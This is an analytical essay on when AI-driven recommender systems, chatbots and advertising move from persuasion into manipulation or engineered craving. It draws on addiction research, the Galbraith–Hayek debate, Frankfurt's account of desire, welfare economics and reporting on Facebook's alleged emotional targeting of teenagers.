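# Persuasion and engineered craving in AI-driven consumer products: where manipulation begins

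## What persuasion, manipulation and craving mean

Persuasion and manipulation are both ways of getting a person to do, believe or want something. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes considerable recent interest in it to worries about its use online and through other technology. Some consumer software uses each person's past behaviour to predict what will hold their attention or get them to buy something. Video feeds work this way, and chatbots and shopping assistants can too. Much of the time these products give people what they came for, but some also change what people want. Lawmakers, courts and researchers disagree about when that is manipulation.

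A person might open a video app at 10 p.m., meaning to watch for fifteen minutes, and still be watching at 11:40. Nobody forced her, and she enjoyed a fair amount of it. To judge whether anything went wrong, we would need to know what kept her watching, and whether she already had the wish to keep watching when she opened the app or developed it while using the app.

### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

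Persuasion is influence that works by giving a person reasons or accurate information to weigh. For example, at 10:15 p.m. a video app notifies a user that the next video is the six-minute second half of a bicycle repair guide she began yesterday. The information is true and relevant to her choice of whether to keep watching, and she can weigh it and still go to bed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

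Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Pushing a person to the floor or locking him up is physical force. A robber who says "Your money or your life" uses a threat, and the victim hands over the money himself because the robber will kill him if he refuses. A video app would coerce its user if it locked away her family photographs until she had watched ten more clips. Consumer apps rarely go that far, so the argument about them is mostly about manipulation.

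Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and will not use force, so he makes her feel guilty, nags her, exaggerates the advantages of his plan, or lets her see that he will sulk. An app might similarly show a banner that reads "This clip disappears in sixty seconds" when the clip will still be there in the morning.

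Taken strictly, that definition covers too much. Dressing well for a job interview and showing smokers a graphic picture of damaged lungs are both non-rational influences, yet few people would call either manipulative. There is no agreement on what makes an influence manipulative, though the main candidates are bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Official documents do not settle the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a description of manipulation that experts often use: influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That description covers the false countdown but leaves out nagging, because people notice when they are being nagged.

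A feed has to put some video first, but that doesn't by itself excuse whatever order the company picks. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice appears that steer people without force) have argued along similar lines that a cafeteria must put something at eye level. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a packed subway car who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing door. The shove isn't excused by the fact that everybody on the car was going to bump into somebody.

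A dark pattern is a manipulative software interface that tricks or presses users into choices they would not otherwise make. An app uses a dark pattern if it plays each new video automatically and puts the off switch four menus down under an unhelpful label. This is also an example of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls sludge, which means deliberately making an action harder than necessary so that fewer people take it. Automatic play with an obvious off switch is harder to classify.

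### Wanting, liking and craving

Wanting is the drive to seek or continue an experience, and liking is the pleasure felt during it. The two usually occur together, so people rarely distinguish them in ordinary speech, and for a long time neuroscientists did not either. In the 1980s, the dominant view was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and that people pursued these things because of that pleasure.

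Kent Berridge's experiments on rats showed that wanting a reward and liking it can be separated. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can judge from their faces whether they like a taste. Berridge and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to suppress the licking, but they did not. The team then destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine supply in two key brain regions in some rats. Those rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

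*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews research on a theory the pair first published in 1993. The theory holds that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people lastingly over-reactive to anything associated with the drug. As a result, they want the drug more without liking it more. Critics of the theory have often missed that liking need not fall either. In one ten-year study, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more while their liking for it stayed high and steady. The most extreme separation of wanting from liking was in rats. When researchers paired stimulation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, with a rod that gave mild electric shocks, the rats kept climbing over a barrier to touch the rod, although the shocks still hurt.

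Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because they use the word more narrowly than usual, to mean a pull that is triggered by cues and can operate without conscious desire. At half past eleven the viewer may feel that pull towards the next clip, get little pleasure from the current one, and want, in the everyday sense, to be asleep.

Craving is a strong, recurring want that can persist when liking fades or when the person would rather not have it. There is probably no sharp line between craving and ordinary wanting. In elaborated intrusion theory, a psychological account described in *An Imagery-Based Road Map to Tackle Maladaptive Motivation in Clinical Disorders*, drug craving is the far end of a continuum that includes everyday desires. For example, wanting to watch one more video at night is an ordinary desire. It starts to resemble craving if the want returns at work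 the next day and the day after, when the person has already decided to leave the app alone.

It is less certain how much of this applies to screens. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs, but now believe that some people develop the same sensitization without them. The brain-imaging evidence they cite concerns gambling, binge eating and compulsive sexual behaviour. They also cite patients with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors. Up to 45 per cent of these patients may experience strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use.

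File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting*”, surveyed 749 people about substances and habits, including social media and television series, that they felt they had overdone in the past year. Wanting rose with the severity and frequency of use, while liking did not change. However, the researchers measured wanting by asking how much willpower people would need to resist, which is close to asking whether they have a problem, and a one-time survey cannot show that use caused the wanting. Heavy users of video apps also do not resemble drug users in every respect. *Research Insights on ‘Problematic Use of Short Video’* found no adequate demonstration of tolerance, the need for ever larger doses, and most teenagers in the surveys it covers used TikTok for a stable three hours or so. The separation of wanting from liking is well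 established, but the claim that a particular product causes this separation needs separate evidence. A trial with chatbot users has begun to provide such evidence.

### How a product learns from behaviour

A video feed runs on a recommender system, software that predicts what a user will respond to and selects what to show. The response it predicts is engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, minutes spent, messages or return visits.

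The process starts with a prediction of how the user will respond. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025) describes how the company's software gathers candidate videos, cuts them to about 1,000 with a lightweight model, and then scores the top 200. The score draws on many estimates, including how likely the user is to watch for more than thirty seconds, share the video, or hide it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that these estimates come down to a simple question, which is how people like this user responded to similar posts in the past.

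The software then puts the highest-scoring video at the top. The viewer watches forty seconds of it and swipes. The company's servers record this, and training adjusts the model so that its next estimate is more accurate for her and for people who behave like her. A chatbot can go through the same cycle with a different measurement. It produces a reply, the user gives a thumbs-up or sends another message, and the developer trains the next version on the result.

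The model learns very little from each round, but there are many rounds. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions about any one person are poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over five in a hundred. The essay argues that the power of these systems lies in the aggregate. It also says that, contrary to popular belief, the ranking relies on patterns in behavioural data and hardly at all on human insight into what hooks people, though psychologists may help to design the buttons.

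### Why a minute watched is weak evidence

Engineers who work on YouTube Shorts, Google's short-video feed, acknowledge that watch time reveals little about what viewers think of a video. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three people who watch the same long video. One scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike", but their watch time is identical. A short watch is also ambiguous, since it can mean boredom or quick satisfaction. Clicks are a worse measure than watch time. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until about 2012, and *Agentic AI* (2026) reports the usual explanation for the switch to watch time, which is that misleading thumbnails won clicks for videos that did not deliver what they promised. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives other reasons why people might engage with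 things they do not value, such as anger at a post or temptation.

Better measurement of behaviour would not remove the distinction between revealed and considered preferences. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines revealed preferences as the choices people make among the options they notice, and considered preferences as the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Minutes watched reflect revealed preferences. The viewer's plan to stop after fifteen minutes was a considered preference, which the log did not record.

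There is some direct evidence that this gap is what people mind. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people for a week and had them rate 1,445 social media sessions. The difference between the time people meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, and length mattered much less once the analysis included that difference. Regret was also higher at night. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and they reported both the overrun and the regret themselves, so a bad mood could have affected both answers.

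Companies can use better measures than raw watch time. Chang and colleagues built a model that combines watch time with likes, dislikes and survey answers, and discounts what a video's length or a user's habits would already predict. In a live test on Shorts, it raised a main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent. But that measure captures liking, and a viewer can like most of the clips she watches in an evening and still wish she had stopped sooner.

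### Four things a product can do with an appetite

A product can predict what someone will want. For example, a video app might show a viewer a climbing video first because she watched six of them last week. The prediction alone doesn't affect her, and a good librarian makes the same kind of guess when recommending a book.

An app can satisfy a user's appetite. For example, someone who opens it to watch climbing videos might watch three, as many as she intended, and close it because she has had enough.

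A recommender can exploit an appetite without changing it. When a user is tired at eleven at night, she will sit through clips that keep her waiting for a payoff, so the recommender shows her more of them. The next day, her tastes are the same and she is no more drawn to the app than before, but the company has gained an extra forty minutes of her time by exploiting a weakness she already had. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) builds a recommender that gives each item separate values for how much it enriches the user and how much it tempts her.

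A feed can also create an appetite or strengthen one. After six weeks, a user might reach for her phone at ten without deciding to, look for a kind of clip that used to bore her, and think about it at lunch. Unpredictable rewards may contribute to this. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a cue more attractive when it predicts a reward half the time than when it does so every time. A feed that shows something good every few swipes has a similar structure, but this similarity doesn't show that people respond the same way. An engineered craving is a new want that is strong, recurs, and exists because the product's design or training objective tends to produce it.

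Sorting a case into one of the four categories does not determine whether it is manipulation. Producing an appetite is not wrong in itself, since a recommender that introduces someone to cello music has given her a want she may be glad of for life. Exploitation can be manipulative even though it leaves the person's wants unchanged. The sorting is also hard in practice. A satisfied viewer and an exploited one can leave the same log, and showing that a product strengthened a want requires knowing what the person would have wanted without it.

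A system designed to predict and satisfy people's wants can also end up exploiting or producing them without anyone intending it. A recommender has to show people unfamiliar videos to learn whether they are interested, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, those trials may give them new interests. If the recommender is trained to maximise minutes watched, it will favour whatever keeps people watching, whether that is a good repair guide or a clip that holds their attention because they are tired. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking formula with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family, but posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach instead. That result could happen without anyone choosing it, which is a problem for the many philosophers who define manipulation as something a person does on purpose. The cases that follow test where manipulation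 begins, starting with advertising, a much older product that critics accused of creating the wants it satisfied.

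## Advertising that creates the wants it satisfies

In the 1950s, economists generally studied how an economy could satisfy more of people's wants without asking where those wants came from. The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect* that they should have asked, because producers were creating many of the wants they claimed to serve. The essay is a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, which attacked the belief that a rich country urgently needs to produce more.

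Economists already had one reason to doubt that belief. A fifth loaf of bread is worth less to a person than the first, so the wants of a well-supplied society should be less pressing than those of a hungry one. Galbraith complained that economists escaped this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different times. If a man was glad yesterday that his roof no longer leaked, and today buys cable television and eccentric loafers, they would not say that the loafers please him less. Galbraith admitted that nobody could prove it, so he asked instead how the man came to want loafers.

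### Galbraith's argument and Hayek's reply

Galbraith's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Producing more goods is urgent only if the wants they satisfy are urgent.
2. A want is urgent only if it is "original with himself", meaning with the person who has it. Above all, it must not come from the process that satisfies it.
3. As a society grows richer, production creates more and more of its wants, partly through advertising and partly because people want what their neighbours have.
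4. So the urgency of those wants cannot show that producing the goods is urgent.

He called this dependence of wants on production the dependence effect, and illustrated it with a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts or orange squash. If the demons came on their own, it would make sense to find him some shirts. But if he had bred them himself, and each new shirt stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

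Galbraith also thought that the need for advertising was a sign that a want was not urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. But someone with high blood pressure may feel well and still badly need to be told to see a doctor.

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted that production helps to create most wants, but denied that anything followed about their importance:

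1. People are probably born wanting little more than food, shelter and sex.
2. They learn nearly all their other wants from the society around them, and would not have those wants if nobody produced the things in question.
3. If that made a want unimportant, the wants for music, painting and literature would be unimportant.
4. Those wants are important.
5. So a want can depend on production and still be important.

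Galbraith wrote that goods have zero urgency if nobody would demand them without contrivance. But nobody wanted novels before novels existed. Hayek pointed out that his own taste for Jane Austen was not original with him, and that schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature, sometimes with the help of people who produce it. By Galbraith's reasoning, a pupil's love of poetry would be worthless because a teacher had worked to produce it.

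Hayek's reply refutes the premise that a want must originate with the person to be urgent. Teaching poetry also gives people a want they lacked before, so anyone who objects to a feed or an advertisement merely for doing this would have to object to teaching poetry too.

Hayek's argument does not address wants that grow when they are satisfied. A reader who acquires a taste for Austen and then reads *Emma* gets something out of it, and she is probably better off than if she had neither the taste nor the book. Some wants may not work like that. In Robinson and Berridge's addiction research, wanting can grow without any growth in liking, and a product with that effect could leave its customers using more of it without enjoying it more. Whether a new want is worth having seems to depend on what satisfying it is like, and Hayek's examples are all of things that people enjoy.

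Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He denied that any producer could, because each one competes with all the others for the same customers, who also learn from one another. Any one company's efforts are therefore only one influence among many. This is a factual claim about the advertisers of 1961, who mostly showed everyone the same thing. It may not hold for an algorithm that learns how each person's tastes shift in response to what it shows.

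### Whether a desire from an advertisement is one's own

Philosophers who took up the dispute in the 1980s were less interested in whether society produced too much than in the buyer's autonomy. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Advertising* defines autonomy as a person's capacity to govern herself by making choices based on her own beliefs and desires. If an advertisement plants a desire and she acts on it, is she still governing herself?

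Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, argued that a consumer who acts on a desire prompted by advertising is usually still acting autonomously. His main examples were of puffery, the legal practice of making fanciful claims for a product, such as Revlon's promise that its Pongo Peach colour would be an "adventure in paradise". He applied Hayek's point to single purchases. A television commercial for the hair dye Grecian Formula 16 might suddenly make him want to look young again, but he argued that this desire would still be his own, just as his taste for Satie's music was his own from the moment he acquired it.

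Arrington held that a desire is a person's own if that person accepts it. He disowned the desire for A-1 Steak Sauce that a repetitive commercial had given him, so in that case advertising had violated his autonomy. But he thought such cases were exceptions, partly because he often bought the same products again "without regret or remorse". He also did not think the buyer of Pongo Peach was irrational, because she wanted a feeling of adventure and got what she paid for if the cosmetic gave her one.

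Robert Arrington allowed that advertising sometimes produces compulsion, as when a man buys a Mazda RX-7 although he knows his family will go short of food as a result. But he defined control very strictly. One person controls another only if he intends the other to act in a certain way, his intention brings the act about, and he intends to supply every missing condition for it. Advertisers seldom meet this definition, since they rely on desires for youth, power or adventure that the customer already has.

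In a footnote, though, Arrington agreed that advertisers control their customers to the extent that they intentionally mould basic desires. Hayek had made nearly the same concession. Both men defended advertising by arguing that sellers don't or can't create people's underlying wants, and neither argued that it would be acceptable if they did.

Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, thought Arrington set the standard for autonomy much too low. He compared two purchases. In one, he reads about a clothes sale, goes to the shop and buys a jacket because he likes its colour and can afford it. In the other, a cinema in New Jersey flashes advertisements for ice cream onto the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys a lot of ice cream in the interval. Arrington had used the same cinema story, and neither philosopher gave evidence for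 it, so it is best treated as a thought experiment. In the story, nobody stops the customers from doing as they wish, but they never really decide to have ice cream.

According to Crisp, all persuasive advertising resembles the cinema case, because it connects a product with unconscious desires for things like power or sex, and the buyer can't weigh a reason he doesn't know he has. Crisp also argued that repeat purchases don't show that people's desires are their own, since people would also keep returning to a product if advertising had been extremely good at giving them desires whose origin they couldn't see. The same objection applies to return visits to an app.

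Crisp's best argument concerned control. In his example, an evil genius has put electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig. The electrodes secretly link the dance to the man's existing desire for power, while the man believes he is dancing because he likes it. Arrington's definition wrongly implies that the genius isn't controlling the man, since the genius relies on a desire that was already there. Crisp proposed instead that one person controls another when he causes the other to act for reasons the other could not accept as good.

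It doesn't follow that all persuasive advertising is like the electrodes. Crisp offered no evidence that puffery works through desires people cannot inspect, and many buyers would readily admit that they like the mood an advertisement gives a perfume. By Crisp's definition, an advertiser doesn't control someone who can sincerely say that. In *The Making of Self and World in Advertising*, the philosopher John Waide found Arrington's argument about autonomy persuasive but still objected to such advertising. He complained that it sells goods by associating them with things like friendship and esteem, which the goods seldom provide, and he thought critics should look at the virtues and vices involved.

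### A craving disowned and a craving endorsed

Arrington took his idea of accepting a desire from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. A person has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

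Frankfurt explained the difference it makes with three drug addicts who may all feel the same craving. The unwilling addict wants to be free of it but takes the drug anyway, so his will is not the one he wants to have. The addict Frankfurt called a wanton has no view about which of his desires he should act on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi teaching page on the essay, he would do whatever was necessary to restore his desire for the drug if it ever weakened.

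The woman who opened a video app at ten, meaning to watch for fifteen minutes, and was still watching at 11:40 may be in the unwilling addict's position. Suppose that by then she wants the next clip and wishes she didn't. On Frankfurt's account, she doesn't identify with the desire that keeps her watching. This fits her complaint better than an explanation of where the desire came from. She is bothered that she keeps watching despite her wish to stop, and doesn't care much whether she was born with a weakness for climbing videos or developed it in March.

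But the fact that she disowns the desire doesn't show that the app manipulated her. A kleptomaniac disowns his desire to steal, though usually nobody else caused it. A case against the app would also need evidence of how its design affected her.

A craving that the user has been led to endorse is harder to judge. Imagine a man who installs a word game that counts the days he has played in a row, congratulates him on his dedication, and introduces him to players who have not missed an evening in years. After a year he wants to play every night and is proud of wanting to. When he notices the urge fading on holiday, he sets an alarm to revive it. He is now much like the willing addict. By the test of endorsement nothing is wrong, because his desires at both levels agree, even though the company produced his pride along with the craving.

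Frankfurt thought that a free will required more than agreement between the levels of desire. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's course notes, he wrote that a person exercises freedom of the will in *securing* that agreement, and that someone can feel the lack of this freedom on realising that the agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Somebody else brought about the agreement in the word-game player. To see this, we have to ask how he came to endorse the desire as well as whether he endorses it, and Arrington's use of Frankfurt left out that history.

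### Judging by tastes before and after

Economists face a similar problem because they usually measure people's well-being by how well their preferences are satisfied. When those preferences change, economists have two measures, one based on the old preferences and one on the new. According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, the Chicago economist Gary Becker said that economists had long been uneasy about advertising because they thought of preferences as "either too stable or too easily manipulated".

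In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) proposed judging advertising twice, first by the tastes people had before it and then by the tastes they had afterwards. Each judgment uses a single set of tastes to compare the situations with and without the advertising. The two judgments are almost the same when advertising changes tastes only slightly, but they can differ when the change is large. The following example shows this with invented numbers and a simple model from Bagwell's (2003) survey of the field, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*.

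A company sells a perfume that costs $4 a bottle to make. A hundred people might each buy one bottle, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $10. The company earns most by charging $7, and thirty people buy. It then spends $60 on a campaign that doubles what the perfume is worth to everybody, so the keenest customer would now pay $20. The most profitable price rises to $12, and forty people buy. The original thirty each pay $5 more, and the other ten are new customers. Profit before the cost of the campaign rises from $90 to $320.

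The extra $5 that each original customer pays is a transfer to the seller, so it does not change the total. The net effect depends on the ten extra bottles, which cost $40 to make, and on the campaign, which cost $60. The bottles are worth $65 to the new customers if we use people's tastes from before the campaign. That is only $25 more than the bottles cost to make, so the advertising leaves society $35 worse off. If we use their tastes from after the campaign, the bottles are worth $130, and the advertising leaves society $30 better off.

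We can't work out from the sums whether to use people's tastes from before the advertising or after it. The earlier tastes have the advantage that the company didn't create them. But if we always judged by earlier tastes, a music course would count as a waste of money whenever the students had been indifferent to music beforehand, which is Hayek's objection again.

Dixit and Norman found that companies advertise too much even judged by later tastes, at least when advertising raises the price. A company keeps spending on a campaign until the last dollar only just pays for itself. Part of that dollar's return comes from charging more to people who would have bought anyway, which doesn't benefit society. So a campaign may do good on the whole, judged by later tastes, and still be too big. Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the result ignores some gains because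 it assumes the product was already going to the people who would value it most after the campaign. That is true in the perfume example, but advertising may well win over people who had no interest before.

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoided the choice between earlier and later tastes by assuming that tastes do not change. They treated an advertisement as a complement to the product, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as butter does for toast. On this view, the perfume buyer always valued prestige, and the campaign made the bottle a better source of it. When an advertisement is unpleasant in itself, the seller has to compensate the audience, for example with a free television programme.

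If that is what happened, the original thirty customers also gained from the campaign. A bottle that was worth $8.50 to them on average is now worth $17, and the higher price takes back only $5 of the difference. The three verdicts on the same campaign are far apart:

| How we value the perfume | Change for buyers | Change for company before campaign cost | Cost of campaign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
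| By tastes before the campaign | −$205 | +$230 | −$60 | −$35 |
| By tastes after the campaign | −$140 | +$230 | −$60 | +$30 |
| With advertising as a complement | +$115 | +$230 | −$60 | +$285 |

We can't use sales figures to choose between them, because forty people buy at $12 in every row. Bagwell notes that the complementary view's predictions often depend on assumptions about things nobody can observe, and that people cannot always avoid advertisements they dislike, such as one on a passing bus.

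Cravings pose a further difficulty because each row values a bottle by what people would pay for it, which measures how much they want it. If a campaign or an app made people want something twice as much without making them enjoy it more, Becker and Murphy's method would count the doubled want as a doubled benefit.

### Preferences that people form when asked

We can judge a product by a person's earlier tastes only if she had some, and often she may not have had definite ones. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, rather than reporting ones they already had. The main evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two ways of asking that should give the same answer give systematically different ones. For example, a person may choose a ticket with a high chance of a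 small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet demand more money to sell the second ticket, which leaves it unclear which she prefers.

Some constructed preferences are also short-lived. In experiments by Simon and colleagues (2008), people's preferences shifted as they made a decision. The shift was gone a week later in one experiment and within fifteen minutes in another. The researchers suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions.

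This makes it hard to say whether a product met an existing want or created a new one. A shopper who sees an orange teapot and wants it may have had no earlier preference about orange teapots, and a different display might have produced a different want. That doesn't excuse whatever the shop does to influence her, but "she didn't want this before" is true of many harmless purchases. How long a want lasts may be more informative, since cravings recur, while a preference formed for one decision may be gone in fifteen minutes.

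### Endorsement that survives learning the origin

Hayek and Slovic together largely refute the idea that a want is suspect because something outside the person produced it. A better test is whether the person endorses the want. This test flags the want of the viewer who wishes she could stop, but it fails with the word-game player, because his endorsement came from the same source as his craving.

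Crisp's paper contains a remedy in its attempt to distinguish a liberal education from brainwashing. A student can learn that she holds her beliefs because of her schooling and still think they are true, whereas a victim of brainwashing could not keep his beliefs if he accepted the true explanation of them. A want can be tested the same way, by asking whether the person would still endorse it if she knew how she had acquired it.

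Suppose the word-game player learns that the company tested hundreds of messages of praise on its users and kept the ones that brought back the most people. He might not mind, since he likes the puzzles and has made two friends through the game. If he still endorses the want, it is difficult to see what right anyone else has to call it an imposition. Or he might feel tricked, even though the urge to play may still return at nine that evening. Crisp expected that the cinema audience would go on craving ice cream after learning about the hidden advertisements, but would no longer accept the craving and would resent the management. The test is therefore whether the player still approves of the want after learning how it was produced, since the urge can persist whether or not he approves.

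The test applies only to the want, not to the seller's conduct. A man who lied to get his friend into a concert hall has still lied, even if the friend is always grateful for having heard the cello. The test can also fail when a product has changed someone so thoroughly that he no longer minds being manipulated. Crisp's answer was that not minding might itself be evidence of profound manipulation. He may be right, but a critic who reasons this way will find manipulation whatever the person says, and so no longer relies on the person's own verdict, which was the attraction of the test.

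In practice, hardly any users know how an app came to hold their attention, so a researcher has to tell them or guess what they would think. Users' answers about which wants they approve of may also depend on how the question is asked, just as their other preferences do. A user who has just rated her favourite clips may say she is happy with how much she watches, but if the researcher first asks what time she meant to go to bed, she may say she would like to want to watch less. It would be sensible to ask her both ways, and again a week later.

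## Advertising aimed at teenagers' moments of insecurity

In May 2017, The Australian obtained a confidential 23-page Facebook document. The newspaper's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) described it as outlining how advertisers could reach users as young as 14 at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". According to SFist (2017), two of Facebook's Australian executives wrote it, reportedly for a pitch to a major bank. They listed feelings the company could supposedly detect from young people's activity on the site, such as "worthless", "insecure" and "defeated". IAPP's *Leak reveals Facebook ad campaign targeting teens' emotional states* mentions that the document also covered how to tell when young users were interested in losing weight.

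Facebook confirmed that the document was genuine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017), but disputed the newspaper's reading of it. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said a researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. The company admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

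The dispute reopened in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former member of Facebook's policy team, gave evidence to the US Senate. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she wrote that emotional targeting was widespread during her years there, and that Facebook sold advertisers access to teenagers in fragile states. Her most specific allegation, described in a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), is that a girl who took down a selfie would see advertisements for beauty products and weight-loss supplements. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*).

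Grassley also published messages in which Facebook employees discussed how to respond to the 2017 article. The vice president for global public policy asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or by how they were feeling. The deputy chief privacy officer answered, "that's correct, unfortunately". The messages show that senior staff could not rule out such targeting, but not that any advertiser bought it. *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), a later release from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, describes a 2014 Facebook study of the emotional triggers that lead people to share branded material, based on 1,000 people aged 13 to 24. The senators thought the study appeared to contradict the company's 2017 statement, but it is weaker evidence than the messages because a company can study young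 people's emotions without selling a tool that targets them. In July 2026, Grassley complained that Meta had still not fully answered his questions (Grassley, 2026).

Whatever Facebook did, we can ask what would be wrong with targeting teenagers when they feel insecure. In the University at Buffalo's *Facebook has ability to let advertisers know when teens feel ‘worthless.’* (2017), the law professor Mark Bartholomew described targeting fragile emotions as "crossing a line between trying to persuade people and manipulating them". Suppose a fifteen-year-old posts a photograph of herself and deletes it twenty minutes later. Software infers that she feels insecure and shows her an advertisement for a slimming tea, with an accurate price and a picture of a thin, happy woman. She buys the tea. Most people would probably agree with Bartholomew that this is manipulation, but philosophers disagree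 about what makes it manipulative.

### Influence that stays hidden

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. They use the Facebook document as an example and point out that the company never denied being able to target teenagers this way.

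The girl knows that she is looking at an advertisement, but not that deleting the photograph prompted it, and she has no easy way to find out. To count as manipulation, the influence also has to exploit a weakness. A shop that advertises ropes to someone who has watched a lot of climbing videos isn't taking advantage of any weakness in how he decides, though he may not realise why he is seeing the advertisement.

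*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) compares two groups of friends trying to influence you when you love martinis but shouldn't drink. The first group parades the finest martinis in front of you. The second group secretly wants to keep you sober, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. The paper concludes that only the second group manipulated you, even though it led you to the better decision, because you knew what the first group was doing and could allow for it.

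Cass Sunstein has objected that hiddenness is too hard to define, because people never know everything about what influences them. If a government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that people only need to be able to rely on ordinary assumptions. A smoker can see that the health authorities are using fear and disgust to get him to stop. The girl might assume she is seeing the tea because she is a teenager, but she would be wrong about why it appeared at that moment.

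Open guilt trips are a harder problem for this account. Suppose a mother says to her adult son, "After all I've done for you, you'd spend Christmas with *her* parents?" She hides nothing, and he knows exactly what she is doing and tells her so, but he cancels his trip anyway. The philosopher Anne Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists them as an example.

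Susser and colleagues answer that if the son can't resist, his mother has coerced him, and if he can resist but doesn't, he has acted on bad reasons. Neither claim is convincing. They define coercion as removing a person's acceptable options, and the mother hasn't removed any, however guilty her son feels. And he could act on bad reasons and still be manipulated, since giving people bad reasons is one of the main ways to manipulate them. In their shorter paper, they suspect that most open guilt-trippers have tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may be true of some, but this mother never tried to hide hers.

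### Leaving no room to reflect

Sunstein's definition of manipulation doesn't require anything to be hidden. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (abstract on The Living Library), he called an action manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. He changed the wording slightly in his recent book. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's ability to choose with reflection and deliberation, and adds that it has many varieties and no single definition.

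This fits the tea advertisement well. The advertisement reaches the girl when she is unlikely to ask whether the tea works, and it gives her little to think about if she does. The guilt trip fits too, since the mother gives her son no reason to think that Christmas at her house is the better plan.

Some manipulators need their victims to think hard. Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) opens with Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief so that Othello will believe his wife is unfaithful. Iago heavily engages Othello's capacity for deliberation, because Othello reasons from the evidence to the conclusion Iago wanted. Sunstein's 2025 wording handles this case better than the old one, because planting false evidence hardly respects someone's ability to reason, and he explicitly includes trickery.

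The new wording is less useful in doubtful cases, though. Someone who can't decide whether an advertisement is manipulative will probably find it just as hard to decide whether it respects the viewer's capacity to choose. The older word "sufficiently" was also vague, but it gave us something to examine, such as how much time and information the girl had.

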